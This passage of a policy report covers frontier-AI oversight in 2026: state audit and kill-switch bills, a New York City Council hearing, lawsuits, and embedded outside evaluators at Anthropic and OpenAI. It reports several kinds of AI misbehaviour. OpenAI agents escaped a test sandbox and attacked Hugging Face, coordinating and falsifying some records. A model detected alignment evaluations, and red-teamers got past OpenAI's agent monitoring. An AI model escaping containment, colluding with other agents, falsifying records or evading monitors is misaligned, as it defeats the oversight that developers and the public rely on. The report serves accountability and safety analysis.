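4. Make developers report a wider range of loss-of-control incidents.

CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024. More than 100 staff had supported it, so their opinion alone was not enough. By 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies, Coxon's resignation had alarmed the public, and the executives had called for a slowdown. Newsom may also run for president. The order's wording suggests that the incidents mattered most, because it describes the insiders' calls as a reaction to them.

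The officials published their recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November. The recommendations would let the state halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. A developer could challenge the order in court, but the halt would stay in force unless a judge suspended it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Licensed organisations would test models throughout development and give regulators their unredacted findings.

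Several other proposals resemble what insiders have requested. Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, as the Cambridge paper suggested, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also lists a proposal that the state consider assigning auditors to companies rather than letting companies choose their own.

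Testimony from Rif Saurous of METR supports that idea. Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, so that the developers keep working with them. This account is more convincing than a company's denial would be, because Saurous is an auditor.

None of this is law. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December, and any bill they pass next year will go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.

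### Illinois and New York

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and to provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs. California has so far left such audits voluntary.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. In its report, the auditor must explain any important departures, assess the developer's internal controls and whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power, and disclose its own conflicts of interest. The state attorney general and the emergency management agency can see the report, and the public gets a summary.

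The audit will be better at showing whether a company kept its promises than whether its models are safe. If a company promises in its framework that staff will examine each model for ten days, the auditor can find out whether they did, but doesn't have to decide whether ten days is long enough. The review of internal controls could still uncover problems like the launch pressure that David Robinson described at OpenAI.

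The California committee noted that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Illinois legislators passed it in May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings of that autumn. Staff had been asking for outside audits since 2024, but the visible support for this bill came from their employers.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It does not require audits. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal.

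| Measure | Must a developer hire an auditor? | Who sees the findings? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Yes, every year | The public, with redactions | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | No | No audit to see | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The company under audit | Signed; auditors must register from 2029 |
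| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | State officials; the public gets a summary | Signed in July 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No audit to see | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

All of these state laws could lose force if Congress decides to override them.

### The New York City Council hearing

The New York City Council questioned both insiders and companies at a hearing on 5 October 2026. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). Coxon came voluntarily. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified by video under subpoena.

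Coxon told the council that unless the industry changed course, it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control", and that this could end in human extinction. A month earlier he had said only that control could be lost in the most aggressive scenarios. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. When Speaker Julie Menin asked how to weigh safety against competition with China, he answered that American companies were building "our own adversary here at home" by developing AI that does not share people's goals.

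The three also made checkable claims. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). An auditor could test the second claim by comparing how long reviewers spent on a sample of changes in 2024 and 2026. Kokotajlo said OpenAI had taken days to discover that its agents had reached the open internet before the Hugging Face break-in. He left the company in 2024, so he was relying on what others had found out.

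Turner had tried to stop Google's agreement with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. Caitlin Kalinowski had complained of similar haste when she left OpenAI over its Pentagon agreement. Complaints from people at two companies are better evidence of a habit than a single complaint, and it should be possible to check Turner's account against emails and dates.

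### How the companies answered

Menin said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Meta also took part. SpaceX's AI unit ignored a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it.

Menin asked the four company representatives to put a number on the worst-case risk, and none could. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, said she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was acceptable. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that Menin called this "flippant at best".

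Dwyer's answer was better than Menin acknowledged, because nobody has a reliable way to produce the number. Dwyer also said that developers should not train a model without "an extremely strong case that we can keep [it] under human control". The council could have asked to see that case for OpenAI's newest model and asked who outside the company had checked it.

When council members asked about the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether the company had fired them for sharing information. She said OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation, Dugan reported in the Wall Street Journal. The companies' representatives testified under oath, but an oath adds little when the witness had no part in the decision. Finding out why OpenAI dismissed the researchers would require questioning the managers who dismissed them.

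OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said they supported safeguards such as outside evaluators. Google's Alice Friend preferred a comprehensive federal framework. When asked who is liable when AI causes serious harm, she said that what is illegal without AI is still illegal with it.

### The city's bills

At the time of the hearing, the council was considering ten bills. One, sponsored by Menin, would give whistleblowers who report violations a share of the fines the city recovers from AI companies. Another would require outside validation of some systems before deployment in the city and let people harmed by AI sue developers in certain circumstances, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The council was also considering a city-run kill switch.

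A reward might persuade some people to come forward, but it would have to compete with what AI companies pay. If the city fined a company $1 million and gave the whistleblower 20%, the $200,000 reward would be less than half a year's pay for a typical Anthropic engineer. The reward would also depend on a violation, so Coxon would have received nothing for his posts, which described a danger but alleged no offence.

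A city also has limited reach. It can refuse to let a system operate in its hospitals or schools, but a developer could still train the model in another state and use it internally there. Coxon told the council that kill switches "may be helpful in the short term" but were unlikely to be enough in the long run. He wanted a slowdown in frontier development, which New York City has no power to order. Menin hopes the city's laws will encourage the federal government and other places to follow.

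### Former staff in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning the charitable purpose he had given it money for. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later controlled the company that built and sold its models. By early 2025 OpenAI was planning to end that control.

In April 2025, 12 former employees asked the court to accept an amicus brief, a document in which people outside a case offer a judge their view. They included Kokotajlo, Saunders, Steven Adler, Rosie Campbell and Todor Markov. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that removing it would break a promise. They said managers had used this structure to recruit them and had told staff to take the company's charter seriously. The charter pledged OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it if that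 project came close to AGI first. The former employees feared that a company answering mainly to investors would never honor that pledge.

The OpenAI staff were good witnesses to what the company had told them when they joined and how its leaders spoke about the charter. It was up to the court to decide whether those statements created a legal duty.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made the decision after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit as a charity. Former employees had also signed an open letter to both attorneys general in April. The letter and the brief may have added to the pressure, but the attorneys general had the power to block the plan, and nobody has published what persuaded them.

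Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified under oath in October 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a memo before they dismissed Altman in 2023. The 52-page memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Under questioning, Sutskever acknowledged that much of the material had come from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the other people involved. Someone who read only the memo might have thought he had seen everything in it himself.

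At the trial in spring 2026, Campbell testified that OpenAI had become more focused on products during her time there, a complaint that Jan Leike and Saunders had made two years earlier. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict did not settle whether the former employees were right about the nonprofit.

### The suits of November 2026

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

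The choice of company leaders makes legal sense because American courts generally let a plaintiff use what a company's leaders have said as evidence against the company. A researcher who has resigned would normally have to testify in person, and the other side could question whether training models qualifies them to predict extinction. But the nonprofits will still have to show that building a model breaks the law, and even a chief executive's forecast doesn't prove that.

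California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI the same week the state published its recommendations. He is trying to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks its agents have already carried out, CalMatters reported. A court can examine those attacks without deciding how likely extinction is. If the case depends on what OpenAI knew beforehand, the most useful witnesses could be the two employees who reportedly warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in.

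## How far has independent review of frontier AI come?

Courts and legislators usually examine an AI company after something has gone wrong. An outside evaluator can do so while the company is still building a model, but only if the company gives it access. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices, though on very different terms.

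### What makes a review independent

Companies call a review "independent" even when they control a good deal of it. Five questions help to show how much:

1. Who chooses the reviewer, and who pays?
2. What can the reviewer see?
3. Can the reviewer publish without the company's consent?
4. Can the company end the arrangement?
5. Does anyone have to act on the findings?

A review can do well on one of these and badly on another. In spring 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR unusually good access, which included their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. But METR first wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which unpublished facts could appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

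Anthropic and METR have tried a partial solution to this problem. For METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic let METR read a full risk report, including passages removed from the public version. METR couldn't reveal those passages, but it could tell readers whether Anthropic had good reasons for removing them.

Listed companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, so those auditors don't meet every test of independence either. But the law requires the audit, and regulators can punish an auditor who approves false accounts. Evaluators of frontier AI have a reason to be lenient if they hope to be invited again, and in the US they have no such legal backing yet. Even Illinois's audit requirement starts only in 2028.

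### Who revealed what about Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face then published a technical timeline, and OpenAI presented a reconstruction at Black Hat, a security conference, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found other incidents in which its models exceeded the limits of a test. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the break-in, and METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked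 Hugging Face* (2026).

The public therefore heard first from the victim, and outside testers identified the incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August. By November, California's attorney general had called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* disclosed that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. A law requiring tests only before a public release would not have covered the model.

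### What the investigators added

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the outside investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

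The investigators also concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. In about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, an agent had falsified something, always on a small scale. This matters to other developers because they rely on similar records to monitor their own agents. In October METR (2026) argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

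One of the three later called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That is a personal judgement about future risk, and the figures in the report are not enough to support it. The figures are still valuable to readers who disagree with that judgement.

### What the investigation depended on

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could study. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI investigated, and the changes it planned to make. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job.

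OpenAI at first planned for the investigators to spend two days on site. After they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The additional visits improved the work. On the last one, the investigators learned that they had mistaken an agent's name for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

Even six days was very little time for the roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts OpenAI supplied. If the three investigators had divided them up and worked eight-hour days, they would have had less than seven minutes for each. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' analyses often left out key details or were wrong, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at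 all* (2026).

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI limited them to 30 in the public one. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

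Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and that this concern influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. No contract imposed this pressure, and they stood by their conclusions. Their openness makes the report more credible, but investigators with a legal right of entry would not have faced the same pressure.

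A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, thought OpenAI's terms were far too restrictive. They wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the US, required by law if necessary.

METR also wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of that data and testing whether the behaviour changes. Such experiments could help explain why the agents acted as they did, whereas the August investigation mostly established what they did and what they wrote about it at the time.

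### From the September pledges to Anthropic's contract

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development and promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day, promising evaluators "employee-like access".

In private negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They worried that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from being embedded at two developers at once. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions.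 OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic's position had softened by 15 October, when it published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

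Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's published case for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, found that the company had disclosed no independent check of its unpublished evidence on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio could provide such a check for the August report, but Anthropic could stop it from publishing any disagreement. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after SecureBio's review.

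METR has already shown what evaluators can learn with better access. In November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was much of the reason. METR had studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that METR's work had begun well before the new arrangement for embedded evaluators.

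The Cambridge paper said the debate about self-improving AI lacked this kind of evidence. The evidence is still incomplete. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates, and METR's researchers did not entirely agree with each other.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company gave each of four organisations a separate task.

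Apollo Research has the longest assignment with a published end date. A team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

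METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR's proposal. The two have provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house, thezvi reports. This is a significant gap, because an in-house prototype was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.

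Goodfire, which studies how models process information internally, is the hardest to describe as an independent reviewer. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is more like specialist help than an inspection.

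Critics quickly compared all this with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

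thezvi's objection is more important than the lack of Slack. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Yet many of the complaints from OpenAI staff have been about exactly that kind of thing: a skipped approval, a dropped testing requirement, a launch date that left too little time. Apollo could do excellent work on whether models deceive their developers and still learn nothing about any of these.

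An outside evaluator with a narrow assignment can still find faults that the company has missed. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as METR had in part of Anthropic's system that March.

### Government testers

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which gives them a different kind of independence. They can also draw on government expertise in weapons and cyberattacks that a nonprofit would find hard to match. But they test unreleased models by agreement with the developers. In its 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final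 candidates for release.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good results less reassuring, whether the developer or an independent body runs the test.

Neither institute can stop a release, though other parts of government sometimes can, as the US Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 showed. The American institute belongs to that department, so a bad test result could reach an official with some power to act. But no law requires the department to issue an order in response.

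The table compares the main arrangements.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI | British and American institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays? | Anthropic chose METR; donors fund METR's work | OpenAI chose all four; METR takes no fee | Governments fund them; companies decide whether to let them test early |
| What can they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exclusions | Selected models, records and staff, different for each | What the company provides |
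| Can they publish without consent? | Yes, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute | In part; OpenAI can redact secrets and ask for delays | It varies, and some findings stay private |
| Can the company end it? | No law requires it to continue | No law requires renewal after the pilots | Companies can withdraw voluntary access |
| Must anyone act? | No | No | No, though other officials may have powers |

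METR's position at Anthropic is the best of the three on access and publication, but all three do badly on the last two questions. The White House accord doesn't require anyone to act on a finding, because it leaves the response to each company's directors.

### Who should pay?

Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it reviews or depend on it for money. METR meets that standard fairly well. Its funders are individuals, charities and public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But it depends on developers for access and for free use of their models.

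Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, is a harder case. Anthropic will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but a damning report on a business partner could still cost it sales.

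Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that the industry has no settled way to fund independent review. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government money. With a pooled fund, several developers would pay in and somebody else would assign the reviewers. A developer that disliked a report could complain about it, but could not give the next contract to a more agreeable firm.

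### International scientific bodies

Governments also want advice from scientists who don't work for a developer. Three bodies now offer it, but only one has a way to obtain a company's private records.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises research for governments with the help of more than 100 experts. It draws mainly on published papers and company documents. It cites company staff mostly for their research, and seldom for accounts of what happened at work. The report is a good source on whether tests can detect deception, but its contributors can't demand test results that a company hasn't published.

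The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. They serve in a personal capacity and cannot inspect a developer or compel it to answer questions. The panel's advantage is that it includes scientists from many countries that have no frontier developer and little say over existing ones.

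The EU's scientific panel has stronger legal backing. Under the AI Act, its experts must be independent of AI providers. They can send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and they can ask the European Commission to demand information from the developer. The Commission can also evaluate the model, appoint panel members to help, and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

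Governments did not design any of the three to take testimony from company staff. In Europe, however, employees can report to the AI Office, which also receives the panel's alerts. No other international arrangement connects these two sources of information so closely. The Office's officials could compare an insider's account of a weak safeguard with the panel's concerns and then ask the developer for the relevant records.

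On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The call is not binding, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so a successor would have to pursue it. The UN could give such a framework wide legitimacy, but inspectors would still need permission from the US and China to enter the companies that matter most.

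### Security, cost and the shortage of reviewers

Each person with access to a company's secrets is another person a spy could steal them from, and evaluators are targets too. The evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

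Working on company hardware in company offices and keeping model architecture off limits both reduce this risk. Six extra people also add little risk at a company with thousands of employees, especially if William Saunders was right that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could once have stolen its best models. Security concerns justify careful vetting and controls, but they are a weak reason to refuse access to all outside reviewers.

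Cost is a bigger problem for the evaluators than for the companies. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in an article that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, a large sum for a nonprofit, but Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If that money goes mostly to firms with commercial ties to developers, the least independent evaluators could grow fastest.

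There are also few people who can do this work, and many have worked for the companies they would review. Joe Benton, Josh Engels and Mikita Balesni have all moved between developers and evaluators. A reviewer may go easy on former colleagues or a possible future employer, but someone who has never trained a frontier model could easily miss what a former insider would notice at once. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which seem more practical than excluding people who have worked at AI developers. However, a long cooling-off period would further reduce the number of available reviewers.

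### Could a weak review be worse than none?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Krell pointed out that big banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, so a bank can't remove them if it dislikes their conclusions.

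Krell expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. Readers may assume that they also checked whatever they didn't reach. A company could then mention its independent evaluators in every announcement, and the public might relax even though nobody had looked at the riskiest system. This danger is real, particularly if legislators treat voluntary review as a reason not to pass a law.

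John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic in the same article. He called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for and hoped it would become standard. The results so far partly support his view. Small teams found holes in two companies' monitoring and measured an acceleration at Anthropic that nobody outside the company had been able to measure.

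The best protection against false assurance is a plain statement of what the reviewers did not see. Wijk and colleagues gave one in August, and Apollo insisted on the right to publish the limits of its work at OpenAI. Such statements help only if people read them, and a minister or journalist who sees "independently assessed" in a press release may never get to the page that lists the exclusions.

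### Why reviewers and staff need each other

Even an evaluator with access to every document in a company has to choose which ones to read, and employees can save it weeks by helping it choose. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx said of employees. The August investigation covered what the agents did, not what managers had known, so it did not examine the warning about monitoring that two OpenAI employees reportedly gave.

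Staff need evaluators just as much, because an engineer who says publicly that monitoring is weak may be unable to prove it without revealing how the system works, and the company can just disagree. METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's monitoring and got past it, which produced evidence for that kind of worry that no executive could dismiss as one employee's opinion. They could also publish the finding without exposing anyone who had raised the problem earlier.

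OpenAI's current rules make such cooperation difficult. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. That would identify the employee to the company, which dismissed three safety researchers in October after a dispute that partly concerned outside contacts. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list, and that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. That process may work for a technical detail, but it is much less suitable for a complaint about the manager who would have to confirm it.

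METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's leaders have encouraged employees to work directly with METR's team. But the employees have only the company's assurance that this is safe. Neither California's SB 53 nor the proposed federal whistleblower act lists outside evaluators among the people staff can report to with legal protection.

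Charlie Bullock's doubt about protecting disclosures to private safety organisations is generally reasonable, because anyone can found one. It is less persuasive when a company has already vetted the evaluators, given them badges and let them read its internal records. Legislators could protect only conversations with those evaluators. This would expose few additional secrets, and employees could point evaluators to the right file without first asking the company's permission.
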